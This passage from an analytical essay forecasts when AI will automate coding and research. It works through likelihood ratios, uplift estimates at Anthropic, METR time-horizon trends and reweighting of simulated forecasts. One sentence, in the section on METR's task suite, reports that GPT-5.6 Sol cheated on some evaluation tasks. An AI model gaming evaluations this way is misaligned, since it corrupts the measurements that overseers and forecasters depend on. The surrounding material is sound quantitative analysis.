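| 25% | 4.2 | 38% | 53% | 9.3 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 85% | 97% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 65% | 77% | 7.5 |

Suppose all four runs are equally likely, and "short" means 99% automation within five years. The two runs with fast automation are short. A measurement in January 2027 gives 65%. One short run and one long run predicted exactly that. The other short run's prediction was too high, and the other long run's was too low by the same amount in log-odds. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, however precise the measurement was.

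A reading of 25% in January 2026 would also have had a ratio of 1, since both speeds are compatible with that start. But the two readings together fit only the run that takes 3.3 years. If each reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, their joint ratio is 5.6, which raises the probability of that run from 50% to 85%. Multiplying the separate ratios would have given 1 and left the probability at 50%.

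The result depends heavily on the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.5, the joint ratio is only 1.2, which raises a probability of 50% to 54%.

In this model, an automated share of $f$ corresponds to an uplift of $1/(1-f)$, so 65% automation means an uplift of 2.8. If the true uplift is 2.8 and the noise is 0.5, the measured uplift would fall between 2.1 and 4.0 about two thirds of the time. With noise of 1, that range would widen to 1.7 to 6.0.

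### What measurements of uplift show

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* forecast full coding automation later than its predecessor did, in large part because it assumed less speed-up from AI before that point.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. This doesn't imply an eightfold increase in research, because coding is only part of the work. *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up only the coding. Under a standard production function, the uplift is then $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8.

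This estimate of the uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91 whether code is a good or poor substitute for other research work. If it's a poor substitute, researchers would spend most of the time they save on other things, so it would take about a 23-fold coding speed-up to have produced eight times the code. If it's a good substitute, they would code for more of the day, and about a 5-fold speed-up would be enough. The uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up routine code more than important code.

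A bigger worry is that a line of code in 2026 may be worth less than it used to be. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Applying a middle value of 1.83 to Anthropic's figure reduces Kwa's estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. Staff may also be writing code that nobody would have bothered with before, or coding more because it has become fun. Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, thought the real increase in code could be closer to 2.5-fold. Taking the same square root gives an uplift of 1.6.

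Self-reported uplift is higher, with Anthropic's staff estimating theirs at a factor of 4 in a March 2026 survey. Developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, so they overstated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.5. Correcting the staff's estimate by the same factor would give 2.7, but nobody knows whether people still overestimate by that much now that the tools have improved. The trial has become difficult to repeat because developers now so strongly prefer to work with AI.

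These readings, from 1.6 to 4, describe the same company at about the same time. They convert to automated shares of 37% to 75%, though the conversion is rough because Kwa treats AI as extra researchers in his model and as making each researcher faster in his July estimate. If the range covers one standard deviation on either side of the true value, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.8 in log-odds. The likelihood ratio for the pair of readings in the worked example would then be 1.5 instead of 5.6.

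Anthropic has also said that AI has sped up its overall progress by well under a factor of two. This is compatible with a labour uplift of 2.8, because research also needs compute. One formula that Kwa cites raises the labour speed-up to the power 0.55, and $2.8^{0.55}$ is about 1.8. That is close to the 1.7 that Lifland and his colleagues later inferred from METR's investigation of Anthropic. Before looking at the number, a forecaster has to decide which of these quantities her model predicts. Otherwise, she could report the same facts as 4, 2.8 or 1.8.

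### Readings over time

A single measurement can't distinguish fast automation from slow, so the trend matters more than the level. Anthropic's code output per contributor was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 times, then 8 times. Kwa's rule, which takes the square root of each multiple, gives uplifts of 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8.

The full half-year gives a $1/v$ of about 1.1, if Anthropic's effective compute grew at the assumed 13-fold a year. That implies faster automation than the fastest in Kwa's range. Using only the last two readings gives about 2.5, near the middle of Kwa's range. The same three quarterly readings can therefore support quite different dates for 99% automation, depending on which reading the forecaster starts from.

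Correcting for longer code lowers the uplift figures, but extrapolating the corrected series would give an earlier date for 99% automation. Dividing all three output figures by 1.83 lowers the latest uplift to 2.1 and the earliest to 1.2, so the log-odds of automation rise more steeply than before. Evidence that uplift is lower than people think therefore doesn't by itself show that automation is further off.

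Epoch AI looked for a similar trend at a different company, using a method that doesn't rely on counting lines. It examined changes that 41 core contributors had made to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three language models estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change. Epoch AI then added up the estimates for each contributor's working day and counted the days whose output would have taken at least 24 hours:

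| Quarter | Contributor-days | Days with at least 24 hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, second (part) | 101 | 2.0% |
| 2025, third | 422 | 0.7% |
| 2025, fourth | 578 | 1.0% |
| 2026, first | 913 | 5.1% |
| 2026, second (part) | 844 | 8.2% |

The first row amounts to two days, so the rise since late 2025 is the more reliable comparison. It coincides with the jump in Anthropic's code output, which makes it less likely that either is a quirk of one company's records. But both companies may have changed how they work at about the same time. Both measures would jump if engineers started handing whole projects to agents, and it would take more readings to tell whether the rapid rise continues or was a single step.

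The language models ranked the changes in nearly the same order, but their estimates of size differed. For the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the results as an upper bound on the time AI saved, because engineers without AI would have built less, or something simpler, rather than the same things by hand.

A test with a fixed goal avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on people's impressions of their own productivity. METR gave six AI models up to \$10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that contributors to a public project had already optimised heavily by March 2026. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that AI agents' contributions to that project had so far been small. Because so much optimisation had already been done, the test may understate how useful AI is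 in ordinary research.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI is already useful enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

Here $g_A$ and $g_R$ are the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. Both have been roughly 3-fold a year, so the first term is about 1. The last term is how much AI capability improves with algorithmic efficiency, about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for every 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The middle term is how much an extra ECI point adds to research effort, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

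Almost no direct evidence exists on the middle term, so this estimate is rough. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't established any uplift. If the self-reported uplift of 4 is correct, each point raised uplift by about 9%. Kwa's figure of 2.8 would make it 6.5%. Both percentages are probably too high, because a researcher's uplift applies only to the part of research effort that comes from labour.

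The conclusion that acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining could still be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year when all stages of training are counted. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the requirement falls from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the requirement. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the economists involved, call the calibration "very loose" in their note *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

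Visible acceleration wouldn't establish whether AI research is amplifying itself either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar condition and finds that self-amplification can begin before progress visibly speeds up, and that progress can be rapid without it. For example, more chips could raise scores steeply even if AI did no research.

Weak feedback in 2026 would be little evidence that 99% automation will arrive late rather than early, because it is roughly what Kwa's model predicts even in runs where automation arrives early. In the runs he shows, algorithmic efficiency never grows faster than exponentially, yet most still reach 99% automation by the early to mid-2030s through growth in compute and ordinary research.

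## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

Code counts and staff surveys gave very different uplift figures for Anthropic. AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, is easier to measure consistently, and METR has tracked it since early 2025.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's method, published in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), starts by timing people on a set of tasks. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal that a program can check. METR pays skilled professionals to do them as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.

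Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ln h-\ln t]\big)$$

Here $t$ is the task's length and $\beta$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A task of length $h$ has a 50% chance of success, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon on the same curve is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

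For example, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes. Those figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.77. On that curve, Opus 4.5 has a 77% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 29% chance of completing a 16-hour task.

These percentages are averages over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and sometimes completed the rest. A horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. METR's human times are for people new to a project, who need longer than employees who already know the code.

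Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means the horizon doubles in a fixed time.

### The trend and its revisions

In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228. It published doubling times, in days, for both:

| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
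|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

(METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old readings in both columns.)

On both task suites, growth since 2024 has been much faster than the overall trend of doubling every seven months. But the change of suite also made recent growth look faster, because it raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of the older GPT-4 by 57%. The human times for the longest tasks are also the least certain. METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours.

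On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its software had penalised steep curves, so every curve came out slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the short tasks, and a curve that falls too slowly from there reaches 50% at too long a task length. METR reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.5 went from 320 minutes to about 294 (the 4.9 hours above), and Claude Opus 4.6 went from about 14.5 hours to 12. The doubling time since 2023 hardly changed, going from 131 days to 129.

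The suite then began to have too few tasks that were hard enough for the newest models. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of about 17.4 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, 71 hours if it leaves out those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counts cheating as success. METR didn't consider any of these numbers robust.

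METR published its newest measurement on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

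Starting from Opus 4.5's corrected value, the horizon would reach 40 hours in late November 2026 if it doubled every four months, or in August 2027 if it doubled every seven. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, before either date. The new tasks make this comparison rough, but there is no sign that the faster trend has ended.

### From a horizon to an arrival date

A trend line has no arrival date until the forecaster adds a required horizon, the horizon at which she expects the milestone. The rest is arithmetic:

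$$\text{time to arrival}=\text{doubling time}\times\log_2\frac{\text{required horizon}}{\text{current horizon}}$$

METR's 2025 extrapolation used a required horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* repeats METR's two reasons for choosing a month: an AI that outperforms people given a month should be able to write large applications, and a month is about how long a new employee takes to become useful. The extrapolation reached that horizon in 2030 using the trend since 2019, and in 2027 using the faster trend since 2024.

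The choice of required horizon can matter even more than the doubling time. Starting again from Opus 4.5 at 4.9 hours, the Automated Coder (AC) would arrive on these dates:

| Horizon the AC requires | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (167 hours) | 5.1 | mid-2027 | late 2028 |
| 1 year (2,000 hours) | 8.7 | late 2028 | late 2030 |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 12.0 | late 2029 | late 2032 |
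| 1,200 years (2.4 million hours) | 18.9 | early 2032 | late 2036 |

These dates assume a 50% success rate. If the AC has to be 80% reliable, the extrapolation for Opus 4.5 starts from 49 minutes instead of 4.9 hours. That adds 2.6 doublings, which take 10 months at the faster rate and 18 months at the slower one.

Errors in the human completion times have a fairly small effect on forecast dates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every reanalysis, although a systematic timing error could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. With a four-month doubling time, an error of that size shifts the arrival date by five months. A bias that grows with task length would be worse because it could make the doubling time itself wrong. This could happen if METR's most capable testers did the hardest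 tasks.

The 1,200 years in the last row is the upper end of Lifland's interval for the superhuman coder. He set it that high because he thought METR's tasks might be a poor guide to real work, so an AI might need a 1,200-year horizon on them before it could handle projects of a few months inside a company. METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than real jobs, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

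A constant difference between tests and real work would be easy to include. If an AI's horizon on real projects were always a thirtieth of its horizon on METR's tasks, the required horizon would be 30 times as long, which adds about five doublings. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the difference is growing. If so, multiplying the required horizon by a constant won't be enough, because each doubling on METR's suite brings the AC closer by less than the one before.

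The November update also found weaknesses outside coding. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. This matters more for a fully automated researcher than for the AC, which only has to replace the people who write the code.

### The coding stage of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model treats the horizon as a function of effective compute instead of time, so the date the AC arrives depends on how fast effective compute grows. In the model, that growth can slow down or speed up, and later doublings of the horizon can require less effective compute than earlier ones.

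To illustrate how much these allowances matter with round numbers, suppose the AC requires a ten-year horizon, which is 12 doublings beyond Opus 4.5's, and the horizon now doubles every four months. If that doubling time stays constant, the AC would arrive in late 2029.

If limits on chips, investment or energy halved the growth rate of effective compute after two years, six doublings of task length would remain at that point. Each would take eight months, so the AC would arrive in late 2031.

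An independent essay, *METR Time Horizons*, gives a different reason to expect a slowdown. The horizon had recently been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The essay suggests that the faster growth came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which an AI practises tasks and learns from its successes. Once this training takes up a sizable share of a developer's compute, it can't keep expanding so quickly. The author therefore expected the slower trend to return in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time reported in November 2026 is evidence against a slowdown in 2026, but one in 2027 remains possible.

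AI that writes code lets a developer set up experiments faster, but the compute available for running them limits the gain. If this feedback doubles the growth of effective compute after two years, the last six doublings of task length take one year and the AC arrives in late 2028. Such a speed-up may already be under way at Anthropic. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the company's recent speed-up, although Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure.

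**Faster-than-exponential growth.** The horizon might grow faster than exponentially even if effective compute doesn't. People manage long projects by dividing them into parts, keeping track of progress and learning what they need along the way. An AI that has mastered these skills well enough for a one-year project may need few new ones for a ten-year project. AI Futures Project also argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. Its horizon would then be infinite, which steady exponential growth can never reach.

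If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the 12 doublings take 29 months instead of 48 and the AC arrives in spring 2028. The required horizon then matters much less. All the remaining doublings, however many, fit into 40 months, so even a 1,200-year horizon arrives in late 2028, only half a year after a ten-year one. (METR found that a steady exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that shoots to infinity.)

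A measurement taken four months after Opus 4.5 would provide almost no evidence about whether later doublings get shorter, because the first doubling takes four months either way.

### The likelihood ratio for a 16-hour horizon

Let "short" mean that the AC arrives before 2030, and let the event be a measured 50% horizon of at least 16 hours (960 minutes) about four months after Opus 4.5. METR's reading for Opus 4.5 in January 2026 was 320 minutes. After four months, a four-month doubling time predicts 640 minutes and a seven-month doubling time predicts about 475. Suppose that measurements scatter around these predictions with a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural log, or a factor of about 1.65. Then

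$$P(\text{at least 16 h}\mid\text{4-month})=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(960/640)}{0.5}\right)\approx0.21$$

$$P(\text{at least 16 h}\mid\text{7-month})=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(960/475)}{0.5}\right)\approx0.08$$

The event is 2.6 times as likely with the faster trend. To get a ratio for the AC, the reader also needs the probability of each trend in short and long worlds. Suppose the four-month trend has a probability of 0.8 if the AC arrives before 2030 and 0.4 if it arrives later. The second figure is fairly high because the AC could require a very long horizon, or today's fast growth could end before the AC arrives. The likelihood ratio is then

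$$\frac{0.8\times0.21+0.2\times0.08}{0.4\times0.21+0.6\times0.08}\approx1.4$$

This would move even odds to 58%. Even conclusive proof of the four-month trend would give a ratio of only 0.8/0.4 = 2.

The 0.8 and 0.4 are guesses, but they can be checked against the table of arrival dates. Three of the four dates before 2030 come from the faster trend, as does one of the four after. If all eight dates are equally likely, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a ratio of 1.6. That is probably a little too high, because the table assumes steady growth and so omits cases where the trend is fast now but slows later.

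Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, between four and five months after Opus 4.5. METR's estimate for the early version was 17.4 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, so the event did happen, but narrowly. Usually a reader should use the exact result, which here would lower the ratio for the AC from 1.4 to 1.3. But METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable, so "at least 16 hours" is a reasonable description of its result.

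The starting value of 320 minutes predates the March correction, while the reading for Mythos Preview includes it. With the corrected value of 294 minutes, the predictions fall to 588 and 437 minutes, and the ratio between the two trends rises to 2.8. The ratio for the AC is still 1.4.

A bigger problem is that this event was picked in hindsight. Somebody who in November 2025 had planned to check the highest published horizon in late March would have found Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, because METR didn't publish the Mythos reading until May. The event would then have failed, which has a ratio of about 0.94 and is very slight evidence for a later AC. (Using the 12 hours itself, instead of only noting that it was below 16, gives 1.1.)

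*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) looks back on a forecast that avoids this problem. On 14 January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the highest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of about 15 to 40 hours. By early March, after the Opus 4.6 measurement, she already thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

A better event is one set at her median, "at least 24 hours by the end of 2026". Starting from Opus 4.5's corrected horizon, a four-month doubling time gives about 47 hours by then, and a seven-month doubling time gives about 18. With the same spread, the event has a probability of 0.91 under the faster trend and 0.27 under the slower one, a ratio of 3.3. The ratio for the AC is about 1.5, barely higher than before, even though the trends have had 13 months to diverge.

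The work-week (40-hour) horizon that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra would count as this event, although it was measured on a different set of tasks than Cotra had in mind. When METR last changed its task suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%. If the new tasks raised GPT-6 Astra's horizon by the same proportion, 40 hours would correspond to about 26 hours on the old suite, which is still above Cotra's median.

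## Conditioning simulated timelines on observed progress

The likelihood ratio for a 24-hour time horizon updates the odds at only one dividing date. A forecaster who still has her Monte Carlo runs can instead give more weight to the runs that predicted what happened. This gives her a new probability for every arrival date and shows which parameter values fit the data best.

### Discarding runs that miss the data

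In the simplest method, each run produces a simulated measurement, and the forecaster discards every run whose measurement doesn't match the real one. Statisticians call this approximate Bayesian computation. The six-case model combines three gaps to the threshold with two growth rates, and its test of growth is right 80% of the time. If the forecaster runs each case 1,000 times and the real test result is "fast", she keeps about 800 runs from each of the three fast-growth cases and about 200 from each of the three slow-growth cases, or about 3,000 in total. About 1,800 of these reach the threshold within 8 years, so the probability of a short timeline rises from 50% to 60%, the same result as the likelihood ratio of 1.5 gave.

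A real measurement such as a 12-hour time horizon will never match a simulated one exactly, so the forecaster has to choose a tolerance. Accepting anything from 6 to 24 hours keeps runs that fit the data poorly, but accepting only a few minutes either way leaves almost no runs.

People do something similar without running simulations. In Redwood Research's update on GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt recalls seeing fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an 8-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's was a little over 2 hours, so he could drop that scenario. But the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically, so a continuation of the historical trend didn't fit very well either.

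Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors, a method he published in 2021, are the simplest case of conditioning. The only observation is that nobody has built AGI yet, which here means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. Each year since AI research began in 1956 counts as one trial, with the same unknown chance of success. If $p_1$ is the chance in the first year, then after $n$ years without AGI

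$$P(\text{AGI in the next year})=\frac{1}{1/p_1+n}$$

Davidson's central choice for $p_1$ was about 1 in 300, based on how often other ambitious research goals have succeeded. At the end of 2026, after 70 years without AGI, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1 in 370. To make the same update by simulation, the forecaster draws an annual chance for each run, simulates the years since 1956, and discards the 19% of runs in which AGI has already arrived. The remaining runs tend to have lower annual chances.

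Seventy years without AGI therefore cut the annual chance by only about a fifth. A starting estimate of 1 in 100 would fall by about two fifths, to 1 in 170, because AGI's absence is more surprising under that assumption. Davidson also tried counting trials by growth in researchers or computing power instead of years, which gives a higher chance in the near term because both have grown quickly. No version of the method can take benchmark scores into account.

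### Weighting runs by likelihood

Discarding runs wastes most of them when the data are precise. Importance weighting keeps every run and gives it a weight equal to the probability that it assigned to the actual measurement. (For a continuous measurement, the weight is a probability density, so the forecaster needs no tolerance.)

After a "fast" reading, each case with fast growth has a weight of 0.8 and each case with slow growth has a weight of 0.2. The short group has 1.8 of the total weight of 3.0, again 60%. The average weights in the short and long groups are the two probabilities behind the ratio of 1.5. Reweighting is therefore the same calculation as computing the ratio, except that it doesn't require a dividing date in advance.

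Unequal weights mean that some runs contribute much more than others. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, where $w$ is the weight of each run:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

In the six-case model this is $3.0^2/2.04$, or about 4.4. The six weighted cases are roughly as informative as 4.4 equally weighted ones.

The loss is much worse when the data are surprising. Suppose that 10,000 runs make predictions that follow a bell curve, and that the measurement noise is half as wide as the spread of those predictions. The effective sample size then depends on how far the measurement falls from the average prediction:

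| Distance from the average prediction | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 6,000 |
| 2 standard deviations | 1,450 |
| 3 standard deviations | 245 |
| 4 standard deviations | 20 |

With 20 effective runs, the new median date depends mostly on chance. A forecaster can fix that by doing more runs or by drawing more of them from the region that fits the observed progress. But the runs that fit will still all come from the far tail of her distributions, and she probably set the shape of that tail by picking a convenient curve while thinking about the middle of the distribution.

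### Updating as readings arrive

If the test result is "fast" again, and the test's errors are independent, we multiply each run's weight by the same factor again. The weights become 0.64 for fast growth and 0.04 for slow growth, and the probability of a short timeline rises to 65%. Squaring the ratio of 1.5 would give 2.25 and a probability of 69%, which can't be right, because even a perfect test of growth has a ratio of only 2. The effective sample size falls to 3.4.

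Weights become more unequal as readings accumulate. Particle filtering deals with this by resampling after each reading. The forecaster copies runs with large weights, drops most of those with small ones, resets all the weights to be equal, and simulates forward to the next reading. The method works well when runs contain random events, such as a chip shortage or a sudden algorithmic advance, because identical copies then develop differently.

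Copying runs works less well for quantities that never change within a run, such as the threshold. After several rounds of copying, thousands of runs may share the same few thresholds. Forecasters can nudge each copied value slightly to restore some variety. If most of a timeline model's parameters are fixed within each run, weighting the original runs by all the readings together may work just as well.

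### How AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts

Forecasters rarely use any of these methods. They usually look at the new data, choose new parameter values by judgement, rerun the model, and adjust the output for whatever they think the model leaves out. The AI Futures Project has published enough of its revisions to give some idea of how much of each change came from data.

**December 2025.** With Lifland's median parameters, the date for the superhuman coder (SC) moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the five years roughly as follows:

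| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |
| AI speeds up research less before the SC | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments limits progress | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years, part of the first row, clearly comes from a new measurement, which showed that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than predicted. Claude Opus 4.5 had done well on the 50% horizon, but the calculation doesn't use that. Most of the rest came from changes to the equations. The old model left out the fact that software improvements get harder to find, and it had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the SC. This fits the forecasters' statement that modelling improvements had changed their views more than new evidence had.

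A bug fix has no likelihood ratio. Someone who relied on the old model should correct for the bug, but someone who never used it has no reason to move her own forecast date by five years.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder (AC) moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project lists the reasons but doesn't say how many months each one moved the forecasts. The forecasters had switched to METR's new task suite and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They also shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, and Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought the AC required.

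Extending a steady exponential from Opus 4.5's 80% time horizon of 49 minutes gives a rough split of Kokotajlo's change. The faster doubling time accounts for between two thirds and three quarters of it, depending on which parameter changes first, and the lower requirement accounts for the rest. The proportions may differ in the actual model, where doublings get easier.

The new task suite may explain much of the shorter doubling time. METR's measured doubling time since 2023 had fallen from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one. Reducing 5.5 months in the same proportion gives 4.4 months, which is close to what both forecasters chose. The new measurement is still evidence about the pace of progress, because the new suite probably measures past progress better, but it isn't evidence that progress sped up in early 2026. A forecaster who had already allowed for error in the old suite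 should have changed their estimate less.

In August 2026, the project added two more ways to set the effective compute that the AC requires, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and one on revenue. For the coding method, Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making coding 2 times as fast, that the AC corresponds to 20 times, and that the speedup minus 1 doubles every 5 months. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC would arrive in about May 2028.

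Those guesses already discount Anthropic's staff surveys heavily. The speed-up estimates in the surveys had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about 2 months, or 3.5 after a correction for an unusually capable model. If Kokotajlo had used 4 and 3.5 months, the AC would have arrived about a year earlier. He gave the surveys less weight because staff probably overestimate their own speed-up and because researchers he respects thought it was growing more slowly.

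All three methods gave similar dates, and the forecasts moved only slightly earlier. AI Futures Project felt somewhat more confident as a result.

Kokotajlo also moved his AC date one month earlier because of a comparison with the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75%. Slowing the scenario to 65% of its original pace moved its takeoff from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. This method conditions on observed progress with a single parameter, assuming that whatever has slowed progress so far will slow the rest of the scenario, up to the arrival date, by the same proportion. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this was too simple because they expected growth in training compute and staff to slow down.

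### The November filter

In November 2026 the forecasters formally conditioned the model. They kept the August parameter distributions and selected the runs that matched their reading of METR's report, in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In those runs, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) was February 2027. A company reaches the SAR milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

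Lifland and colleagues then also conditioned on AI having sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May. This made the predictions slower, because conditioning on the latest reading alone had favoured runs in which progress was exploding. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but the rise was typically even faster in the runs that passed the first filter.

The selected runs can also be checked against evidence about other quantities, such as AI's research taste. In the median run, AI's research taste already matched a median human researcher's in September 2026. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers. METR's failure to get useful evaluation designs from AI models suggests that AI's taste is lower. If it is well below the median researcher's, many of the selected runs match METR's number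 for the wrong reasons and should get less weight.

The result depends on how closely a run has to match 1.7. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's total acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Treating that range as a 90% interval gives a standard deviation of about 0.25 in natural log. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the runs predicted a factor of 1.1, 16% predicted 1.3 and 4% predicted 1.7. A strict filter would keep only the runs that predicted 1.7. Weighting all the runs by how well they match 1.7, with noise of 0.25, would give those runs 13% of the total weight and the runs that predicted 1.1 57%.

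The strict filter would therefore give a much earlier date than the evidence supports, unless METR's figure is more accurate than METR suggests. Outsiders can't judge the figure's accuracy. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important evidence. An Anthropic co-founder agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

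The filter also used data from only one company. A run might predict a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic and rapid growth on OpenAI's real research tasks. The first prediction fits METR's report, but the second conflicts with the slow growth at OpenAI described in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. To include both sources, the forecasters would need a link function for messy work as well as for benchmarks, and would need to allow for real differences between the companies.

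Lifland and colleagues considered the February 2027 date alongside simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and concluded that the SAR would probably arrive sometime in 2027. They also began looking for errors in the model. This was sensible because the model had given the observation a probability of under 4%, and reweighting only changes the probabilities of futures the model already contains.

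### Recovering an implied ratio

When forecasters publish only their old and new beliefs, a reader can work backwards to a likelihood ratio, as Cotra did for her own 2022 update. The reader needs the probability of the same milestone by the same date, before and after:

$$\text{implied ratio}=\frac{P_{\text{new}}/(1-P_{\text{new}})}{P_{\text{old}}/(1-P_{\text{old}})}$$

In December 2025, Lifland gave the AC a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and put his median in 2032. A smooth curve through those points gives about a 38% chance of arrival before mid-2030. In April, he moved his median to mid-2030, which raised that chance to 50%. The implied likelihood ratio is the new odds divided by the old odds, $1/(0.38/0.62)$, or about 1.6.

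This number is small for a revision that moved his median by nearly two years. His old distribution was wide, with a 10% chance that the AC would arrive after 2085, so a modest change in the odds moved the median a long way. Someone with a narrower distribution would have needed much stronger evidence to move their median as far.

Published medians often aren't enough to calculate a likelihood ratio. In August, Kokotajlo gave the SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and in November he thought it would probably arrive in 2027. These forecasts are for different dates, so dividing their odds wouldn't give the ratio. If his probability of the SAR arriving before 2028 rose from 30% in August to 60% in November, the implied ratio would be 3.5, but both probabilities are guesses.

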